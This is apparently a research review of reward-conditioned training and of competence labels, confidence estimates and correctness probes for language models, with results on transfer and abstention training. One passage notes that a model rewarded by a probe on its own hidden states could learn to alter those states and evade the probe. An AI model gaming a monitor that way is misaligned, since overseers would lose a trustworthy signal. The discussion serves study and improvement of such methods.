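The best-known early system, *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), plays games and controls simulated robots. It learned from recorded play in which a label before each action gives the total reward the player collected from that point on. In use, developers enter a target total, and a program subtracts each reward from that total as the model earns it. On nine sets of movement data, where an expert scores 100, the model averaged 74.7, compared with 46.4 for imitating the same records without the labels.

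*Quark* (2022) describes a similar method for language models. The model writes replies, and a program scores them and sorts them into bands. The model then trains on the replies, each labeled with a token for its band. Next, it writes new replies with the top band's token added to the prompt, and the cycle repeats.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) added such tokens to the pretraining text. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of text. In one experiment, they used a classifier to estimate how likely each sentence was to be offensive, then put a "good" token before sentences below a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. When generating text, the model always started from "good". Its text had an average toxicity of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without the tokens.

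The researchers also tried to reduce leaks of personal information and to improve the style of computer code. Removing the worst documents from the training data worked nearly as well overall, but for leaks and code it reduced the models' general ability more than any other method. The tokens let a model learn from bad text without imitating it, but they did not make the models safe against hostile prompts. The amount of bad text these prompts drew out rose with each round of attack and showed no sign of levelling off after ten rounds.

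Starting early reduced leaks of personal information. The model with tokens throughout pretraining scored 0.0013 on this measure, where lower is better, while models that received feedback only in the last half or the last tenth of training scored 0.0018 and 0.0023. Developers can't easily add competence labels this early, because what a model knows keeps changing during pretraining and the labels would soon be out of date, so they have to add them later. However, Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that both behaviour and general ability fell noticeably for the first 100 million tokens after the "good" and "bad" tokens were added to a finished model. Labels written in ordinary words would probably be easier to learn.

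*Safety Pretraining* (2025) also uses labels to steer a model away from bad text. It scatters a warning token through unsafe passages during pretraining. When the model writes, a search procedure avoids continuations that make the warning token likely.

Whether a sentence is offensive depends on the sentence itself, so a sentence can't be "good" in this sense by luck, but a good result in a game or from a guess is often a matter of luck.

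### A worked gamble

Suppose a player chooses between a risky option, which pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and a safe option, which always pays 50. The risky option is worth only 10 on average. If the player picks each option half the time, a record of 1,000 rounds should look like this:

| Label (amount won) | Risky rounds | Safe rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 | 0 | 500 |
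| 0 | 450 | 0 |

A model trained on this record and asked for 100 takes the risky option every time, because every example labelled 100 came from that option. It wins 10 on average, which is less than the 30 it would average by choosing at random. If asked for 50, it always takes the safe option and wins 50. Collecting more rounds doesn't help, because the proportions in the table stay the same.

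Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give the formula for what such a model learns from unlimited data:

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, g is the requested result, and β is how often the original player chose that action. For the risky option and a request for 100, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.05 = 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives the chance that the player took the action, given the result. A good decision depends instead on the chance of each result, given the action.

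Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this with a game that offers two gambles and a safe option worth 1. The Decision Transformer method averaged −0.02 at best. Their remedy, ESPER, groups the recorded games so that a game's group is unrelated to how chance events turned out, then labels each game with its group's average result. In the worked gamble, all 500 risky rounds would get the label 10 and all 500 safe rounds the label 50, so asking for the highest label would produce the safe choice.

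ESPER scored a perfect 1.0 on the gambling game. It also raised the best score from 0.80 to 0.99 on Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 on the number puzzle 2048. The maximum score for both is 1.0.

### When asking for a high score works

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a model can reliably reach a requested result only if an observer would learn nothing extra about how chance events turned out from knowing that result. A payout of 100 doesn't meet this condition, because it reveals that the gamble succeeded.

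Brandfonbrener and colleagues put a limit on how far the model can fall short of the result requested:

shortfall ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

In this formula, ε is the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual effect, α is the share of records that achieved the requested result, and H is the number of steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. The target also has to fall by each reward as it arrives. When every action always has its usual effect, ε is zero and the model achieves the requested result, as long as the data contain examples of it.

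A little randomness matters much more when the requested result is rare. For a single decision with ε at 1%, the shortfall is at most 0.04 if half the records achieved the result. If only 1% did, the limit rises to 1.02, which is more than the whole range of possible rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing. High scores are usually rare, so requests for them are usually the least reliable.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that results change continuously as a small amount of chance is added to a fully predictable environment. This is compatible with the examples in which Brandfonbrener and colleagues show large losses from very little chance, because the requested result in those examples becomes rarer as chance shrinks, so 1/α grows as fast as ε falls.

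Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that the damage comes from the choice of label. If the label marks success or failure at the real objective, imitating only the successes never lowers the success rate. When rewards vary in size, a developer can keep this guarantee by labeling each outcome a "success" at random, with probability proportional to its reward. In the worked gamble, every win of 100 would count as a success, and so would half of the safe rounds, giving 50 risky successes and 250 safe ones. A model that imitates them chooses the safe option five times in six and wins 43.3 on average, up from 30.

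This kind of label can produce only small improvements. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitating successes raises the success rate from 50% to just 50.005%. Developers may therefore prefer to count only high scores as successes. In Russo's simulation with 100 options, a moderately high threshold improved results more than the unbiased label did. When the threshold was too high, training favoured options that scored poorly on average but occasionally scored very high, and the model did worse than before training.

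A model that doesn't know the answer to a new question has no information about what makes one guess right and another wrong. For the model, this is the same as chance, and Paster and colleagues count missing information of this kind as a source of randomness. Russo, however, treats text generation as free of chance because each token simply extends the text before it, and a right answer to a question does stay right however often the model repeats it.

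### Lucky guesses labelled as knowledge

Scoring a model's answers can produce the same gamble. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and developers label each training example with its score. Only a right answer scores +1, so a model asked for +1 never abstains. If it has a 10% chance of getting a question right, it will still guess, and it will score −0.8 on average.

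Competence labels can hide the same problem. If developers assign "known" because one sampled answer happened to be right, the label reflects how that attempt turned out, which nobody could have known beforehand. The table shows what different rules for assigning "known" would do with 1,000 questions that a model gets right 90% of the time and another 1,000 that it gets right 10% of the time by guessing.

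| Rule for "known" | Firmly known questions labelled "known" | Guesses labelled "known" | Chance that a new answer to a "known" question is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, and it is right | 900 | 100 | 82% |
| At least one right in ten | 1,000 | 651 | 58% |
| At least six right in ten | 998 | 0 | 90% |

Under the first rule, if developers train on the same answers they used to assign the label, every "known" example shows a right answer. The model learns that "known" means certainty, when the real chance of a right answer is 82%. One "known" example in ten is a lucky guess stated as fact, which teaches the model to guess when told that it knows. The one-in-ten rule includes even more lucky guesses.

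Averaging over many samples removes most of the effect of luck. A label based on the share of right answers, or on a strict cut-off such as six in ten, reflects what the model usually does, much as ESPER's labels reflect what usually follows from a choice.

A predictor given only the question can achieve something similar even if developers graded just one answer per question. Nothing in the question shows which guesses were right, so its best prediction is the average for questions of that kind. In the example, a predictor that could distinguish the two groups would predict about 90% for one and 10% for the other. But a predictor that has memorised its training questions will have memorised the lucky results too, which is another reason to use held-out labels.

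Replies can contain hindsight, just as labels can. If developers pair a label of "10%" with the correct answer from an answer key, they train the model to state facts it hasn't learned. The training data should also include the failures. In the gamble, if the 450 losing rounds appeared under the same label as the 50 wins, the data would give the model no reason to prefer the risky option.

None of the experiments described here directly tests lucky "known" labels, and the closest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems with and without seeing a correct solution. When the model saw the full solution, its use of words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from about 183 per reply to 9. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800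 correct replies, written either with the solution shown or without it.

| Training replies | AIME 2024 (competition problems) | MATH500 (easier problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| Written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| Written with the solution in view | 20.2% | 65.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the last model copied a confident style that depended on information it no longer had. The replies written with the solution in view were also about six times shorter, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of removing expressions of doubt from the effect of removing working steps. The model also received no label when it was used, and it was solving problems rather than recalling facts. Still, the result shows that training on correct replies can seriously harm a model when those replies were written with knowledge of the solution.

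### Asking for more than any example achieved

A developer might also request a score higher than any in the training data. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compared two kinds of model on a simulated walking robot. Both generally achieved about the score requested, up to near the best in the data. When the request was higher than that, Decision Transformer's performance held steady. RvS, a simpler network, also held up when its training data were good, but its performance fell sharply when most of the records had low scores.

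The researchers suspected that Decision Transformer was ignoring impossible targets. It receives the target as a separate token, which its attention can skip. When they merged the target with the description of the robot's situation, so that the model could not skip it, performance collapsed for high targets here too. A model that still performs well when given an excessive target may therefore be ignoring it.

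Their remedy gives more weight to the best records. For RvS, it also raises the labels on some of those records above the real maximum while leaving the actions unchanged, so the model learns to respond to an excessive request with its best known behaviour. Average performance rose by 18% for RvS and 8% for Decision Transformer, which needed only the reweighting.

Asking for better results than the data contains sometimes helps. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer could occasionally exceed the best result in its data, as in the video game Seaquest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that predicts future states as well as rewards and usually did best when given targets above the highest return in its data. No rule seems to cover all these cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training does not constrain what a model does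 with a target far above the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the whole method as a form of imitation, limited by what the examples cover.

A competence label can be out of range for a particular question even if it is common in the training data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' results for limited data require the requested result to appear often enough in every situation, not just in the data as a whole. For example, "known" might appear on half of all training questions but never on questions about minor medieval bishops. If a question about one of these bishops is then falsely labeled "known", the model has not been trained on that combination. It may ignore the label, which would be harmless, or it may make up an answer, much as BlenderBot gave mostly wrong answers when forced to sound confident. Training on a real predictor's labels, including its mistakes, would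 give the model some examples of these combinations.

A request seems to lower a language model's performance much more easily than it raises it. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 on its own right and wrong answers, each preceded by a written review of it. After training, the model was given a review and wrote an answer to fit it. On MATH500, it got 68.5% right after a very positive review and 17.1% after a very negative one. The original model scored 63.8%, so praise added about 5 points and criticism removed about 47. If competence labels act like this, a false "unknown" label could make a model's answers worse as well as more hesitant.

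Asking for good answers also did no better than discarding the bad ones. The original model averaged 27.0% across five mathematics tests. Training with reviews raised the average to 28.8%, while training only on right answers, without reviews, raised it to 30.4%. The large gain came when Luo and colleagues had the model answer new questions after a favourable review, collected a new review of what it actually wrote, and trained it on the answer paired with that new review. This raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as the 38.4% from ordinary reinforcement learning.

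Part of that gain probably comes from replacing the requested review with an honest one, which shows the model when a favourable label did not lead to a good answer. Developers could do the same with competence labels by asking new questions with "known" attached, grading the answers, and correcting the label wherever the model usually fails. Without such a check, a model may learn to accept whatever it is told. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that models trained on written feedback may learn to follow it even when it is wrong.

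## Does the behaviour carry over to new questions, subjects and labels?

A system trained on trivia may fail in two ways when it answers questions about tax law. The predictor may mislabel the questions because it has no record of how the answering model does on tax questions. The answering model may also misuse correct labels, for example by ignoring "unknown" when a question doesn't look like trivia. Either problem would give users confident wrong answers and needless refusals. Grading more tax questions would help only with the first, because the second requires further training of the answering model.

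### Telling the two failures apart

Developers can separate the failures by asking the new questions twice, once with the predictor's labels and once with true ones. To get true labels, they have to sample the model's answers to those questions and grade them against an answer key.

The numbers below are invented. The model knows the answers to half of the questions in each subject. The table shows how often it makes the right choice, which is to answer the questions it knows and decline the others.

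| Situation | With the predictor's labels | With true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 80% | 100% |
| New subject, predictor less accurate | 60% | 100% |
| New subject, model ignores most labels | 60% | 67% |
| New subject, both failures | 53% | 67% |

A predictor that is right only 60% of the time gives the same score as a model that follows only a third of its labels and answers whenever it ignores one, which is the right choice half the time. Replacing the predicted labels with true ones raises the score to 100% if the predictor was the only problem, but to just 67% if the problem was the model ignoring labels.

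A model that has learned to overrule doubtful labels will score below 100% even on familiar subjects, because it will sometimes overrule true labels. A fair test therefore compares its score on the new subject with its score on the old one, using true labels for both. A model that blindly follows every label would also score well on this test, so developers still need the label-flipping test described earlier.

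### *UALIGN* on unfamiliar questions

Xue and colleagues tested their system on LSQA, a set of 1,025 questions about the society, geography and culture of several countries, including France, Japan and Thailand. They had not trained it on any of these questions. The table shows the same two scores as before, in percent.

| Method | Llama-3-8B precision | Llama-3-8B truthfulness | Mistral-7B precision | Mistral-7B truthfulness |
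|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with two examples | 77.35 | 52.98 | 74.09 | 47.71 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | 73.96 | 49.37 | 79.24 | 52.59 |
| Reinforcement learning without the estimates | 72.18 | 48.43 | 74.49 | 49.67 |
| *UALIGN* | 79.56 | 55.88 | 76.29 | 52.89 |
| *UALIGN* without confidence | 74.25 | 52.06 | 73.15 | 47.06 |

On LSQA, *UALIGN* raised precision by 7.4 points for Llama and 1.8 for Mistral compared with reinforcement learning without the estimates. The gain on familiar questions was 2.7 points for both models. Llama's larger gain on LSQA is mostly due to a weak baseline, since training without the estimates left it about 5 points below plain prompting. *UALIGN* beat plain prompting by only 2.2 points for each model, and each knew roughly 700 of the questions, so that gap could be due to chance. Mistral's best precision came from step-by-step prompting,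 which needs no training.

These scores measure the whole system, so they can't show which part still worked well. The predictors may have stayed accurate, or they may have got worse while the answering model compensated. Better grading during training could also explain the whole gain, as it could on the familiar questions. The estimates raised the reward model's accuracy on LSQA from 70% to 75% for Llama and from 68% to 74% for Mistral. Researchers could separate these possibilities by running LSQA again with confidence measured from ten sampled answers instead of predicted.

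LSQA is also weak evidence that a learned habit of refusing carries over to new subjects. Xue and colleagues reused their TriviaQA examples in the LSQA prompts because the two sets cover largely the same kind of knowledge. Llama also seems to have refused very little. By a rough estimate, using the same calculation as for NQ-Open, it justifiably refused only 1% to 2% of LSQA questions, although it did not know the answers to about 31% of them.

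### How well predictors hold up

A predictor that works on new subjects may not need much training data. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2 and Mistral models to predict whether answers were right. With about 1,000 graded examples, the predictors beat methods that need no training, and 20,000 examples made them only a little better. The predictors did about as well on social science as on other subjects, although the training data contained almost no social science.

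The examples came from 16 datasets, and their variety may have mattered as much as their number. Fine-tuned predictors still worked when the questions changed from multiple-choice to open, but small classifiers trained on unchanged hidden states did not. A fine-tuned predictor trained only on multiple-choice questions even outperformed a small classifier trained on open ones.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained a predictor after replacing every answer in its examples with a wrong one but keeping the original grades. It could learn only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, yet it did about as well as the small classifiers. A predictor that relies on the kind of question would have no basis for its predictions in a subject missing from its training records. The normally trained predictors did much better, so they must also have learned to compare answers with questions.

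Newer results range from almost perfect transfer to complete failure. Xiao and colleagues' shared predictor, trained on eight models' MMLU answers, ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA. It also worked on answers from Qwen3-32B, which was not among the eight models. *KBM*'s labels failed when moved from Qwen2-7B to Llama3-70B, but its predictor was given only the question, while Xiao and colleagues' predictor was also given the answer.

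*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) studies the related problem of detecting claims in a response that a supplied document doesn't support. A separate model processes the document, question and response, and a probe on its hidden states makes the prediction. Leaving one model's responses out of the training data lowered AUROC by at most about 0.02. Changing the task had a larger effect. The probes still did well on question answering in HaluEval, a test of made-up content, but much worse on its dialogues and summaries. The training data included summaries but no dialogues, so training on one kind of task doesn't guarantee good results on the same kind of task in another dataset.

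*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports the worst failure, for probes that learned from TruthfulQA's common misconceptions.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | AUROC if trained on the test's own kind of data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | TriviaQA | 0.896 | 0.895 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Eight models' answers | Qwen3-32B's answers | 0.877 | 0.876 | Xiao and colleagues |
| Document-based responses | HaluEval question answering | 0.837–0.943 | – | Rathmayr and colleagues |
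| Document-based responses | HaluEval dialogue | 0.682–0.804 | – | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| Document-based responses | HaluEval summaries | 0.643–0.704 | – | Rathmayr and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | HaluEval | 0.18–0.47 | 0.99 | *The Confidence Manifold* |

The TruthfulQA probes had an AUROC below 0.5 on HaluEval, so their labels would tend to be backwards there. An answering model that relied on them would do worse than one with no labels. Probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the hidden states did contain a clear signal, but its direction was about 85 degrees from the one learned from TruthfulQA. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that correctness probes fail on tasks very different from those they were trained on, and that combining several probes did not fix this.

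Transfer between similar kinds of knowledge questions seems much easier. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on general trivia to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. The probes also worked on a range of other knowledge datasets, for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements even beat probes trained on MMLU at judging Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU answers.

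The result can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with a baseline of always guessing the more common outcome. A Llama model's probes beat this baseline by 18.9 percentage points on the dataset used for training and by 15.2 on the others. A Gemma model's probes did worse than the baseline on the other datasets, and a Qwen model's probes beat it only slightly even on the training dataset.

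Training on several datasets together improves transfer to new ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, joint training on three datasets raised AUROC on a fourth by 0.23 to 0.42 for Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B and a small Llama model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a lie-detecting probe trained on one kind of lie scored about 0.28 on other kinds, while a probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. This is weaker evidence of transfer, because the second probe was not tested on any new kind of lie.

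Developers may be able to adapt a predictor to a new domain without grading anything new. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used 1,000 correct texts from the new domain to fine-tune the model that supplied the probe's hidden states. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

Labelling new questions "known" or "unknown" requires a cut-off that suits those questions, as well as a good ranking. Xiao and colleagues' MMLU predictor ranked TriviaQA questions well but still needed rescaling. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports a more extreme case, in which a probe cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful requests in one dataset caught only 19% to 34% of those in another. Terven and colleagues moved a calibrated confidence score from TriviaQA to real Google searches without refitting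 it, and they warn that their method offers no guarantee after such a change.

### Labels in new words

A control token has only the meaning that training gives it, so a model could hardly guess what a new one meant. Behaviour learned from labels in ordinary words should carry over better to new labels, because the model may have learned before it saw any competence label that "you do not know this" and "this is outside your knowledge" mean nearly the same thing.

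Two earlier results suggest that the behaviour may not carry over to new wording. Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to a stated confidence threshold until Kumaran and colleagues reworded it, and the models in Huang and Zhang's study often responded differently to two equivalent challenges. Neither study trained models to use the signal, and such training might make the wording matter less or more.

None of the experiments described here trains a model on competence labels in one wording and tests it on another. Xue and colleagues used one simple, fixed template and list this as a limitation. Developers could test this with few resources by training on several wordings, holding one out, and checking whether flipping the label in the held-out wording changes the model's decisions as much as flipping it in a familiar one.

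### Label values missing from training

A model trained on numerical labels may later be given a value between those it has seen. Xue and colleagues' measured confidence scores come in steps of 0.1, so a label of 0.85 could be new. If every value were a separate symbol, nothing in the label would indicate that 0.85 lies between 0.8 and 0.9. *CaptionSmiths* (2025) presents an image-captioning system that instead converts numbers describing a caption's properties into vectors. The paper reports that users can adjust the captions as if with a slider. The analogy is distant because a caption's properties are visible in the text, while a competence label describes the model.

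When a prompt contains two estimates, the combination can be new even if each value is familiar. If nine of ten sampled answers are right and share one meaning, the semantic entropy is about 0.33. But *UALIGN* uses separate predictors for confidence and entropy, so for an unusual question they could predict a confidence of 0.9 and an entropy of 1.5, which no set of ten answers could produce. The answering model was trained on predicted estimates, so its training data may have included a few such pairs, but they could be more common in an unfamiliar subject.

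*The Illusion of Control* (2026) tested text generators on combinations of attributes that were missing from their training data. These models take a numerical code as input, and the researchers compared ways to derive it from the requested attributes. One method works backwards from a classifier to find a code that it assigns to those attributes. Another estimates the average code for texts with those attributes. When half of all combinations were new, the average code gave better control of the new ones than the classifier method did, by 7.4 to 18.8 percentage points. It also beat reusing the code of the most similar combination in the training data, by 2.6 to 9.5 points.

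Each comparison used the same trained models and changed only how the label was converted to a code. A model that seems unable to use a new label may therefore be receiving a poor code for it. This is a third possible cause, in addition to the two in the invented table, and true labels alone would not reveal it.

### Longer answers and tasks with several steps

A single label suits a one-word answer better than a long task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, it will complete the task without a mistake only about 35% of the time. Each step could then fairly be labelled "known" even though the whole task could fairly be labelled "unknown".

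Prasad and colleagues handle this by flagging individual claims in long answers. They trained and tested their Gemma model on long answers, so their results show that labels can work at this length, but not that a habit learned on short questions would carry over. Xue and colleagues say they have not tried *UALIGN* on long answers or on questions that require reasoning. No experiment described here trains a model with competence labels on short questions and then tests it on tasks with several steps.

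The predictor may be a weak point in such tasks. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model starts its answer, whether it will solve a mathematics problem. On the MATH dataset, the probe scored 0.846 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 0.739 for a reasoning model of similar size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On easier school problems, the probe for the reasoning model scored only 0.640. These probes were trained on problems from the same datasets, so a change of subject can't explain the low scores. One probe's score dropped from 0.761 in validation to 0.286 on a final set of 30 competition problems, but 30 is too few for a reliable figure.

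### Use without any label

If the predictor fails or is too slow, the answering model gets no label. A model that always had a label in training may then do worse, as with source labels in pretraining.

Prasad and colleagues' experiment with Gemma comes closest to a direct test. With the probes switched off, the trained model still made about 10% fewer false claims than the original. This wasn't because it said less, as its answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training. There was also no obvious loss of quality, since Gemini chose the trained model's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs. But during training the flags appeared only in a separate prompt, never in Gemma's ordinary writing. The result therefore shows that a benefit can persist without the labels, but it doesn't show what happens when a model is trained to write with labels and they are then removed.

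Without a label, the model falls back on its own tendency to answer or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues estimated this tendency for Gemma 3 27B by offering it the option to abstain without stating a threshold. Gemma was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 38.6%. If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, this point should be at 50%, so Gemma answered too readily. Training with labels could move the point in either direction, and developers would notice only if they measured it without labels.

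### Probes on a model trained to act on them

Training a model to act on a probe's labels also changes the hidden states that the probe uses. Only Prasad and colleagues provide direct evidence on whether probes still work after this training, and it is encouraging. They ran their monitoring probes on the trained Gemma's hidden states. When the revisions stayed outside the answer, the probes caught 61% of the false claims, and 88% of their flags were right. Both figures were slightly higher than the 56% and 85% given earlier for revisions inserted as Gemma wrote.

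The probes that score revisions picked out about equally good revisions whether they used hidden states from the original Gemma or the trained one, though the researchers checked this in only one training run. Developers can therefore run the trained model without keeping the original in memory.

The reward scheme probably helped, because the scores never depended on hidden states that Gemma could change. If developers instead rewarded a model whenever a probe on its current hidden states predicted "known", the model could learn to change those states without learning any facts. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that Gemma had learned to evade the probes, but they accept that longer training might lead it to do so.

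Tsatsos offers related evidence from probes that detect harmful requests. He trained the probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each model, one tuned to follow instructions and one trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on one test and 0.053 on another.

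Geometry partly explains this. If the two classes form equal round clouds and only the direction between them rotates, by an angle θ, a probe keeps cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98%, which was more than cos θ in every case, probably because some of the rotation was in directions that the probes don't use.

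The cut-off was less stable than the ranking. On the base models, the probes at their default setting wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. On the versions trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, they wrongly flagged 38% to 68%. Competence is also a harder case than harmfulness, because further training can change what the model knows but not whether a request is harmful.

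A new probe fitted after fine-tuning can still predict correctness less well than the old one. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three small models on question answering, then fitted new correctness probes to the fine-tuned models. The training did not teach the models to act on a probe. The new probes matched or beat the old ones on TriviaQA, gave mixed results on SQuAD, and were worse for every model on NQ-Open. For Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, AUROC fell from 0.775 to between 0.72 and 0.73.

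During the same training, agreement among Mistral's sampled answers came to predict correctness better on NQ-Open, with AUROC rising from 0.736 to about 0.79. Hu and colleagues link this kind of gain to answers varying less in length after fine-tuning. After fine-tuning an answering model, developers should therefore compare both signals on newly graded answers before choosing one for the labels.

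## Does this work better than self-assessment or filtering answers?

None of the studies described here compares a competence label in the prompt with the main alternatives using the same model, predictor and budget. Several compare the alternatives with one another, and in those tests outside predictors work well for choosing which answers to show, at least on questions like those in their training data. Their results on unfamiliar questions are mixed.

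### Training the model to refuse

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) gave an early example of abstention training in *R-Tuning*. They asked a model every training question once and checked its answers. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In a variant, they replaced the correct answers to the questions it had missed with an admission of ignorance.

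The researchers also compared this approach with filtering answers. They trained one copy of LLaMA-13B to say it was unsure on the half of the training questions where its ten sampled answers disagreed most. They gave another copy ordinary fine-tuning and ranked its test answers by how many of ten samples agreed. They scored both copies by average precision, which is higher when right answers rank above wrong ones. On unfamiliar factual questions, the copy trained to express doubt scored 80.9 and the filtered copy 69.1. Training to express doubt gave the higher score in all twelve such comparisons, across three models and two datasets. But average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, as the models trained to express doubt did, so better judgement may explain only part of the gap.

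Reinforcement learning can directly reward a model for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a right answer +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. The model writes several replies to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a refusal also scored −1, the model would not learn to prefer refusing from a group containing only refusals and wrong answers. The table shows percentages averaged over four question sets, with no search results provided to the model.

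| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, refusal scores −1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

Llama declined questions about as often after TruthRL as after R-Tuning, but after TruthRL it gave 11 more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. TruthRL evidently made it better at choosing which questions to decline.

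The model also did poorly on school mathematics after R-Tuning, declining 91.3% of the problems and getting only 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions cut accuracy to 16.3%, so the training itself had damaged the model's mathematical ability, and refusing most problems may have been sensible.

Wei and colleagues then added fixed labels of what the model knew to the reward. If all 256 sampled answers to a question had been wrong before training, refusing earned +1 and any other reply −1. With search results available, this lowered Llama's average score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changed. The rule also penalized correct answers to those questions, which may have contributed. When refusals otherwise scored −1, the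 labels raised the average from 4.5 to 11.7. Because the labels were used in the reward and not in the prompt, these results are only indirect evidence about competence labels. *UALIGN*, which does put estimates in the prompt, beat R-Tuning in its own tests but was not compared with a method that rewarded abstention.

### Training the model to state its confidence

A confidence token is like a competence label, except that the model produces it after answering. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on their own answers, each followed by a "confident" token if it was right and an "unconfident" token if it was wrong. They kept the models from learning to give the wrong answers. In use, the score is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens.

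The researchers used this score to decide when Llama3-8B should send a question to Llama3-70B. On MMLU, the pair matched the larger model's accuracy after sending it 39% of the questions. When the researchers used the fine-tuned model's probability for its chosen answer instead, they had to send 90%, even though that probability had the better Brier score (0.206 against 0.320). When they trained the token method on a different question set, OpenbookQA, they had to send about 70% of the MMLU questions. Chuang and colleagues compared their tokens only with other kinds of self-assessment, so we can conclude little about outside predictors from these results.

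*Beyond Binary Rewards* does include outside predictors. Its method, called RLCR, trains a model to write an answer, an analysis of its doubts and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one −0.64. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by giving its likeliest answer and reporting its confidence honestly. A logarithmic penalty would not have this property. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

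The researchers compared RLCR with two predictors that score the answers of a Qwen2.5-7B trained only for accuracy. One is a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, and the other is a probe.

| Training data | Method | AUROC, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | AUROC, unfamiliar | Calibration error, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
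| HotpotQA | Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Separate classifier | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Mathematics | Probe | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The classifier ranked answers to familiar mathematics problems clearly better, but RLCR did better on unfamiliar questions after both kinds of training. Much of RLCR's advantage there may come from the model writing out its doubts before giving a number. It need not come from private knowledge of its own ability, for which the evidence is weak. *Beyond Binary Rewards* also reports that the average probability of the answer's tokens, which takes much less compute, ranked familiar HotpotQA answers better than every method in the table, with an AUROC of 0.72. Its calibration error was 0.36, which rescaling could probably reduce.

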